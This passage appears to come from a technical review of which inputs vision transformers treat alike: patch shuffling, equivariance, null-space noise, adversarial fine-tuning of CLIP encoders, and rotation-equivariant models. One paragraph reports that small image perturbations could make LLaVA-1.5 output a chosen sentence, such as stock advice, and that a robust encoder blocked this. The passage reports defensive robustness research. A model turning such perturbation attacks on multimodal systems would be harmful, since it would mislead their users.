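The first two figures imply that the model labelled at least 41.9% of the photographs correctly both before and after shuffling. The 24-pixel blocks cut across some of the model's patches, which the 32-pixel blocks keep intact, and this helps explain why accuracy was lower with the 24-pixel blocks. That accuracy, 32.9%, is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing and the 9.2% that a comparable convolutional network achieved.

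Qin and colleagues also rotated each patch separately by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covered the centre of the image with patches from its edge. Accuracy again stayed well above chance. They describe most of the altered images as very hard for people to recognise, but they didn't test this with volunteers. Their examples include a magpie and a long-haired dog (a keeshond), and some plumage or fur is still visible within the patches. It is also unclear what the correct label for a shuffled magpie should be, so a model that gives the original label isn't necessarily wrong.

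A training experiment gives better evidence of harm. Qin and colleagues trained a ViT only on shuffled images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 79.1%, about 5 percentage points below that of the normally trained model. The gap was 17 points on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and other artistic versions of the same categories. Features that survive shuffling are therefore enough to classify most ordinary photographs, but they work much less well when the style changes.

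Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, also found that ViTs tolerated shuffling better than convolutional networks, and that a ViT without position encoding tolerated it better still. In another test, they blacked out randomly chosen patches. With half the image missing, DeiT-S, a small ViT, was still 70% accurate, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. The larger DeiT-B was 37% accurate with 90% of the image missing.

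Much of this tolerance is useful, since an object doesn't change category when something partly hides it. But the label often stayed the same when the embedding changed considerably. The average correlation between DeiT-B's class tokens for the original and altered images was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches missing, 0.77 with half missing and 0.56 with three quarters missing. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that two images belong to one equivalence class.

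Position can also affect the internal representations of a model that tolerates shuffling. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, shuffled the patches fed to small ViTs but left the position encoding in place. In models trained with a consistent position encoding, tokens at nearby positions still tended to have similar representations, even though their contents no longer came from neighbouring parts of the image. This pattern disappeared in models without position encoding.

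### Features that should move with the image

Shuffling can destroy the object in a photograph, but turning the photograph on its side leaves the object intact. If the representation then changes in a way that upsets the task, the failure is over-sensitivity. How the representation ought to respond depends on its purpose. For a transformation T, such as a quarter turn, an invariant embedding satisfies

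f(Tx) = f(x).

This suits a classifier that only has to name the object. Segmentation, which labels every part of an image, instead needs patch features F that move with the picture:

F(Tx) = T F(x).

This property is called equivariance. If a photograph with a cat in the top left corner is rotated 180 degrees, the features that indicate a cat should move to the bottom right, where the cat now is.

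In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how equivariant the patch features of a small DINOv2 model are. They trained a linear head on the frozen features to segment photographs from the VOC12 dataset. They then transformed each test photograph, computed its features, reversed the transformation on the features and applied the same head. If the features were perfectly equivariant, the segmentation score would not change.

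The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the categories. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a second version of DINOv2 without position encoding.

| Change to the photograph | DINOv2 | Version without position encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Shifted, with wrapping at the edges | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| Flipped upside down | 0.476 | 0.482 |
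| Quarter turn | 0.456 | 0.436 |

Shifts had almost no effect, while flips and quarter turns reduced the score by more than a third. The second version ignores the order of the patches, so a quarter turn can affect it only by turning the content inside each patch. Its score fell about as much as DINOv2's, which suggests that position encoding isn't the main cause of the drop.

The head was trained only on upright photographs, so these results don't show that DINOv2 fails to represent objects in rotated ones. A head trained on both might do better. Some architectures are equivariant to 90-degree rotations by design, but a standard ViT has to learn any such equivariance from its data.

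Patch features can encode position despite the result for shifts. Pawlowsky and colleagues used a linear map to predict each patch's coordinates from its features in microscope images of fairly uniform materials. The map explained 86% of the variation in the coordinates for DINOv2 and 97% for a small DINOv3 model, but only 12% for CLIP and 7% for a ViT trained on labelled images. Similar material therefore has different DINO features in different parts of an image.

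A head can learn to ignore these differences given enough labelled examples, but with few it may treat position as a property of the material. On images of nickel alloys, a classifier that combined DINOv2 with simpler image features scored 0.29 after the first round of labelling, and 0.57 with a version of DINOv2 that the team had fine-tuned to reduce the effect of position. The best scores after further rounds were much closer, at 0.69 and 0.75.

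### Mental rotation and intermediate layers

Some tasks require a model to recognise an object from different angles without treating its mirror image as the same. In a psychology experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two pictures of block shapes and asked whether the second shape was a rotated version of the first or a mirror image. An embedding that kept only the type of object would be useless for this task.

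In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) adapted the mental rotation test for a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, each in three sizes. They used block shapes, strings of letters or invented symbols, and realistic scenes of fruit on a table, with 20,000 image pairs for each version of the task. At every layer, they averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a small network to judge from the averages for two images whether the second was rotated or mirrored.

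Accuracy usually peaked in the intermediate layers and fell towards the end. DINOv3 was the main exception, keeping much of the information about text, fruit scenes and the easier block shapes in its final layers. The supervised ViT generally did worst. Larger rotations were harder, and in the hardest test, where block shapes could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success, and only around layer 18. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, failed at every layer.

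Mason and colleagues suggest that training on category labels favours invariance and discards information about pose. Random mirror reversals during training could contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 also train on mirrored images and did better than the supervised ViT.

Accuracy often rose between the early and middle layers, although no new information about the image enters the network there. The test must therefore partly measure how easily a small network can read pose from the averaged patch vectors. The late decline could also reflect pose becoming harder to read, so it does not by itself show that the final layers merge different poses.

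Averaging the patch vectors also removes information before the small network receives it. Using the class token instead gave clearly worse results, so the choice of readout matters here, as it did for the left-right photographs. A head that received all the final patch vectors could test whether pose information survives to the final layer, but a failure would be inconclusive because a better head might still find it.

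## Training experiments that change which inputs are treated alike

Training experiments change which inputs a model treats alike and then measure its accuracy and robustness, so they can test whether a given change helps. Embedding matching, metamer searches and tests with photographs instead examine a finished model. Researchers have trained ViTs to ignore noise that they already nearly ignored, trained CLIP encoders to ignore small pixel changes, and built ViTs that treat rotated or mirrored images alike.

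### Pixel changes that the first layer ignores

The patch embedding multiplies every patch by one fixed matrix, so part of a ViT's null space follows exactly from the weights. By the rank-nullity theorem, the dimension of a matrix's null space is the number of inputs minus the matrix's rank, and the rank can't exceed the number of outputs. ViT-B/32, a base-size ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, turns 3,072 values per patch into 768, so it must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Liu and colleagues calculated the null spaces of several pretrained models:

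| Model | Values per patch | Outputs per patch | Ignored dimensions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny/16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-S/32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-B/8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

ViT-B/32 splits a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches and discards 112,896 of the 150,528 input dimensions, or 75%. ViT-B/16 discards only 392. Its patch-embedding matrix has enough outputs to preserve every input dimension, but the trained matrix happens to be two short of full rank.

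Unlike the null space of a Jacobian, this null space is the same for every image and applies to changes of any size, as long as the pixels stay within their permitted range. Liu and colleagues used it to emboss a plainly visible conference logo on a photograph. The model's label stayed the same, and its confidence changed by only about 0.0001. No amount of training would let a head detect a mark that lies entirely in this null space.

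The number of ignored dimensions doesn't measure how much useful information the model loses. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so 768 numbers may capture most of what matters in a patch of 3,072 values.

### Noise that the rest of the network nearly ignores

The network is nonlinear after the patch embedding, and no general formula gives the changes that do not affect its output. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for vectors they could add to any image's patch embeddings without changing the output.

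They prove that such vectors exist for a single attention layer under certain conditions. If the tokens have width d and the layer has h heads, each head compares tokens through a matrix of rank at most d/h, so together the heads respond to at most d directions. If two heads share a direction, at least one other direction affects none of the heads, and adding a multiple of it to every token leaves the attention weights unchanged. The proof also requires the comparison matrices to be symmetric and the values not to depend on that unused direction.

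This result doesn't extend to a whole transformer block, because each block adds the output of attention to its input tokens. The vector added to those tokens therefore reaches later layers and may change their output.

The team then searched for suitable noise numerically. For patch embeddings u and noise v, they minimised

average of ‖s(u + v) − s(u)‖ − λ log‖v‖,

where s gives the class scores. The first term makes the noise harmless, and the second stops it from shrinking to zero. A single v had to work for all the photographs.

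On Imagenette, the noise that the search found had little effect on the predictions of ViT-S/32 and ViT-B/32, even for photographs the search had not used. Shuffling the elements of the noise vector v, which preserves its length but changes its direction, made the predictions much worse. The models were therefore insensitive to noise in particular directions, not to all noise of that size.

Liu and colleagues call the set of such vectors an approximate null space. A vector belongs to this set if it changes the model's predictions only a little on average across photographs. This is a much weaker condition than leaving every image's embedding unchanged.

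### Fine-tuning on null-space noise

The next experiment trained ViTs to tolerate more of this noise. Each of its 20 rounds had two steps:

1. Start with large random noise and adjust it until the average squared change in the predicted probabilities falls below 0.03.
2. Train the model for 40 steps to classify images correctly both with and without the noise.

Over the rounds, the noise vectors that met the limit grew longer, which suggests that the approximate null space was expanding. The procedure used about a tenth of ImageNet's training images, but the repeated searches for noise made it take about as long as eight ordinary passes through the full training set.

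Liu and colleagues averaged the results of 11 tests: accuracy on ordinary photographs, four kinds of attack, and six sets of corrupted, artistic or otherwise unusual images.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Ordinary photographs before | Ordinary photographs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 26.5 | 34.5 | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| ViT-B | 34.0 | 39.4 | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B with earlier robustness training | 43.4 | 43.6 | 81.5% | 81.3% |

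The two ordinary models improved considerably, including on unaltered photographs. The model that was already robust gained 0.2, which is too small to show that the method helps it.

Resistance to deliberate attacks remained limited. ViT-S's accuracy rose from 0.7% to 19.1% under PatchFool, which alters selected patches, but only from 4.6% to 9.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises its changes over many steps.

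Standard adversarial training raised ViT-S's accuracy under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, from 13.8% to 39.4%, compared with 26.0% for null-space noise. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 70.5% and made the model worse on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions.

### Does the null space explain the gains?

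Liu and colleagues conclude that enlarging the approximate null space improves robustness. Their control experiment, in which they fine-tuned ViT-S on random noise, supports only part of this claim.

| Test of ViT-S | Before | Random noise | Null-space noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 13.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | 71.1 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 62.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
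| Accuracy on ImageNet-R, artistic versions | 34.7% | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | 14.3% | 14.8% | 25.7% |

Training on random noise produced about three quarters of the improvement that null-space noise did under FGSM, and it did slightly better than null-space noise on ImageNet-C. Most of the benefit in these two tests evidently comes from training on noise of some kind.

On new photographs, artistic versions and sketches, however, training with null-space noise raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, while random noise made almost no difference. If both models trained for equally long, extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

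The difference may come from the direction of the noise or from its length. The search for null-space noise starts with large values and stops as soon as the effect on predictions is small enough, so its noise may be much longer than the random noise. Training on random noise of the same length would separate the two explanations. Measuring whether random noise also enlarges the approximate null space would help.

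### Keeping CLIP embeddings stable

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model more directly to treat different inputs alike. It searches for the small change to each image that most disrupts the model's output, then trains the model to withstand that change. TeCoA, an early method for CLIP by Mao and colleagues, uses labelled ImageNet photographs and trains the image encoder to keep an attacked photograph's embedding close to the text embedding of its correct class.

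Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two weaknesses in this approach. The loss compares images only with the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort embeddings that matter for other categories. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. The length can therefore drift during training, and a language model attached to the encoder may depend on it.

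Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. For a photograph x, it minimises

max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² over all images z within ε of x,

where f₀ is the original encoder, f is the version in training, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. The inner search resembles embedding matching in reverse, because it pushes an image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. Training then pulls the embedding back. If the loss reached zero, every image within ε of x would have exactly the embedding that the original encoder gave to x.

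The embeddings of unaltered photographs change only slightly, so existing heads work with the new encoder without retraining. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the zero-shot accuracy of a large ViT with 14-pixel patches on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The number after each method is the largest change per pixel during training, in brightness levels out of 255.

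| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | Other datasets, unaltered | Other datasets, changes up to 2 levels | Other datasets, changes up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The original encoder fails completely under attack, but after training with either method it classifies between a fifth and almost half of the attacked images correctly. FARE loses less accuracy on unaltered images from the other datasets, while TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose class names it uses in training.

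The loss of accuracy varies greatly between tasks. With FARE at 4 levels, accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which covers ten common kinds of object, but from 77.9% to 63.8% on identifying car models and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. One possible reason is that these harder tasks depend on faint details that the encoder has learned to ignore. Another is that FARE preserves embeddings only for images like its training photographs, which include few satellite views.

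The robustness also carried over to LLaVA-1.5, even though the loss constrains only one embedding per image while LLaVA-1.5 receives patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images by up to 4 levels to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE trained at 4 levels.

The new encoder raised LLaVA-1.5's captioning score from 3.1 to 40.9 under attacks meant only to make the captions worse, but lowered its score on unaltered images from 115.5 to 102.4. The model's score on a hallucination test, which measures how well it judges whether an object is present, also fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

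### Later versions of the method

Much of the work since FARE tries to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that accuracy dropped sharply early in FARE's training, especially when the permitted changes were as large as 8 or 10 levels. Their method adds an explicit limit on how far the embedding of an unaltered image may move:

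‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖f₀(x)‖².

A small extra network learns how strongly to enforce the limit for each image. A larger ρ gives more robustness but less accuracy on unaltered images. In tests on CLIP, this method balanced robustness and accuracy better than adding a fixed penalty to FARE. It was also applied to DINOv2.

The limit guarantees that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1, one of the values used, this permits a change of 0.63, easily enough to change a label. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the method preserves accuracy in experiments.

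Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train one encoder with TeCoA and another with FARE. They add losses that keep the two encoders' outputs on unaltered images similar, and continually average their weights into a third encoder. They report that this combined encoder does better than either method alone.

The training images matter as well as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses web images and captions, as CLIP's original training did, and finds that penalising shifts in the embedding helps preserve zero-shot accuracy. In the paper's comparison, FARE lowers accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points across 14 datasets of unaltered images.

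*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports much worse results for FARE after training on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 41.0%, and to 0.6% under attacks with changes of up to 4 levels. Schlarmann and colleagues reported a corresponding accuracy under attack of 12.5%. FARE's benefit is therefore far from guaranteed, although the two studies used different attacks and training setups.

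Training without labels also had an advantage in another kind of model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies tokenizers, components that turn images into sequences of codes. Training a tokenizer with labels gave the best results on the training task, Imagenette, but severely reduced performance on other tasks, whereas label-free training preserved that performance.

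Other researchers have extended the approach beyond general image encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust too, and *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) fine-tunes place-recognition models using FARE's idea of keeping embeddings near their original positions.

### When a small change alters the meaning

Adversarial training assumes that every image within a chosen distance of a training image should get the same label as that image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed what happens when this assumption is false.

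One defence for classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset came with a mathematical guarantee against changes of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For 87% of test images, the classifier provably gave the correct label under every such change.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried to change which digit people saw without exceeding the limit. For each of 100 images, a program looked for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty volunteers labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

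The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, in line with its guarantee. But it agreed with the volunteers on only 60% of them (63% in the paper's detailed results), and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even for some images that the volunteers labelled differently, which isn't what people would want.

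A digit 3 with white strokes on a black background shows why the limit on pixel changes fails. Someone can darken the strokes from a pixel value of 1 to 0.6 and draw the missing parts of an 8 at 0.4. No pixel changes by more than 0.4, but a person sees an 8 in slightly uneven grey. But moving the original 3 sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.4 therefore allows some 8s and excludes many 3s. At a limit of 0.5, every digit could become the same uniform grey square.

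Changing the radius doesn't solve this problem. With a small radius, the classifier may still be too sensitive to label-preserving changes that fall outside it, while a large radius includes changes that alter the label and so makes the classifier too invariant.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If images with the same label were always closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every other image correctly, by giving each image the label of its nearest example.

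Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the fault because MNIST contains few, if any, digits like the altered ones. A classifier can also score well on the test set by using features that stay the same when the image changes a lot but don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, though people can write an 8 with thick or thin strokes.

Robustness training made this failure worse. When the limit was 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose label had changed, while an adversarially trained network agreed with them on none. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

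These results don't imply that FARE merges photographs of different things to the same extent. FARE limits changes to 4 levels, which is about 0.016 on the same scale, or some 25 times smaller than 0.4. A change that small rarely alters what a photograph shows. Larger limits are riskier. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a patterned change of 16 levels made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain.

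The results also concern labels, and training can affect internal representations differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that in robust models it is hard to find two images that look different but have nearly the same representation in the layer just before the label. This agrees with the metamer studies, in which adversarial training made metamers more recognisable.

### Building in rotations and reflections

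A designer can make a model treat images as the same when they are related by a known transformation, rather than when they are within a certain distance of each other. For example, an aerial photograph of a harbour still shows a harbour when rotated by 90 degrees, although many of its pixels change completely.

In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman build ViTs that give an image exactly the same embedding under every rotation and reflection in a chosen set. Each token has one part that stays constant when the image is rotated or mirrored and other parts that change in a known way, for example by rotating or reversing sign. By the last block, the class token has parts of both kinds.

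After the last block, the model keeps the constant part and replaces each of the others with its length. Suppose one part is the vector (3, 4). A quarter turn of the image changes it to (−4, 3), but its length is 5 in both cases. A part that changes from 2 to −2 under reflection also keeps its length, 2. A classifier that receives only the constant part and these lengths can't distinguish the original image from the turned or reflected one.

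This last step can merge more images than the symmetry requires. Suppose one image produces the parts (3, 4) and (1, 0), and another produces (3, 4) and (0, 1). No single rotation turns the first pair into the second, but both pairs have lengths 5 and 1, so the images get the same embedding unless an earlier block has recorded the difference in the constant part.

Ông and Bökman also prove that, in a fixed architecture, adding symmetries never enlarges the set of functions a model can compute, and usually shrinks it. They tested the models on aerial photographs in 38 categories. The symmetric models did clearly better than the ordinary ViT when trained on 10% of the training images, but there was practically no difference when all the images were used. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the test results may not hold for larger ones.

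Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, tested the idea on models of ordinary size. Their patch embedding applies every filter in each rotated or mirrored version, and later layers share weights between the versions. Positions that a rotation swaps, such as the four corners of the image, share a position vector. If a model has t built-in transformations and n training examples, their bound on the gap between training and test error has the form

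C / √(nt) + O(√(log(1/δ) / n)),

where C depends on the size of the model's weights and embeddings, among other things, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

Using four rotations halves the first term, the same square-root saving as in the earlier theory of invariant classifiers, but doesn't shrink the second. The bound doesn't show how much, if at all, the actual error will fall.

The measured gains on ImageNet varied:

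| Model | Built-in symmetry | Parameters, ordinary and symmetric | Accuracy, ordinary and symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | Reflection | 6 and 7 million | 74.28% and 74.57% |
| ViT-S | Reflection | 22 and 17 million | 78.23% and 78.69% |
| ViT-B | Reflection | 87 and 38 million | 77.18% and 80.28% |
| Swin-T | Rotation | 28 and 28 million | 80.99% and 82.07% |
| Swin-T | Reflection | 28 and 31 million | 80.99% and 81.10% |

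The largest gain, for ViT-B, is also the hardest to interpret. The ordinary ViT-B did worse than the much smaller ViT-S, which suggests it had too many parameters for its training data or procedure. The symmetric version has less than half as many parameters, so part of the gain may come from its smaller size. DeiT-B, an ordinary ViT the same size as the ordinary ViT-B but trained with a different method, reaches 81.80%.

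The result for Swin-T with rotations is better evidence because the number of parameters stayed the same. Fu and colleagues also tested a symmetric Swin-T on object detection on the COCO dataset, where the score rose from 43.7 to 45.4. In segmentation on another dataset, it rose only from 44.51 to 44.86.

Microscope images of tissue have no correct way up, so they suit models with rotation symmetry. *Equi-ViT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaced a ViT's patch embedding with filters made of concentric rings, which respond the same way at any angle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The model was trained to recognise nine types of tissue. Over test images turned in steps of 10 degrees, average accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.8%, and the standard deviation across angles fell from 6.9 to 0.6 percentage points.

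Accuracy on unrotated images fell from 88.2% to 87.0%. The ring filters may discard too much, since a single filter gives the same response even if each ring turns by a different angle. A convolutional network with the same kind of filter reached about 95% in both tests with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Chen and colleagues trained every model without rotated images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new filters would still help an ordinary ViT trained on them.

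### Which merges helped, and at what cost

Treating different inputs alike helped most when their differences were clearly irrelevant to the task. Rotation symmetry made tissue classification more stable and helped with aerial photographs when there were few examples. An encoder that was stable under small pixel changes protected LLaVA-1.5 from altered images, but it lost most of its accuracy on satellite images. Null-space noise gave promising improvements on sketches and artistic images, though the cause of these improvements is less certain.

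Most of these experiments measured accuracy, which gives only indirect evidence about the equivalence classes. Repeating the metamer tests with volunteers on the FARE encoders and the symmetric ViTs would show whether training removed unwanted invariances or only added new ones.
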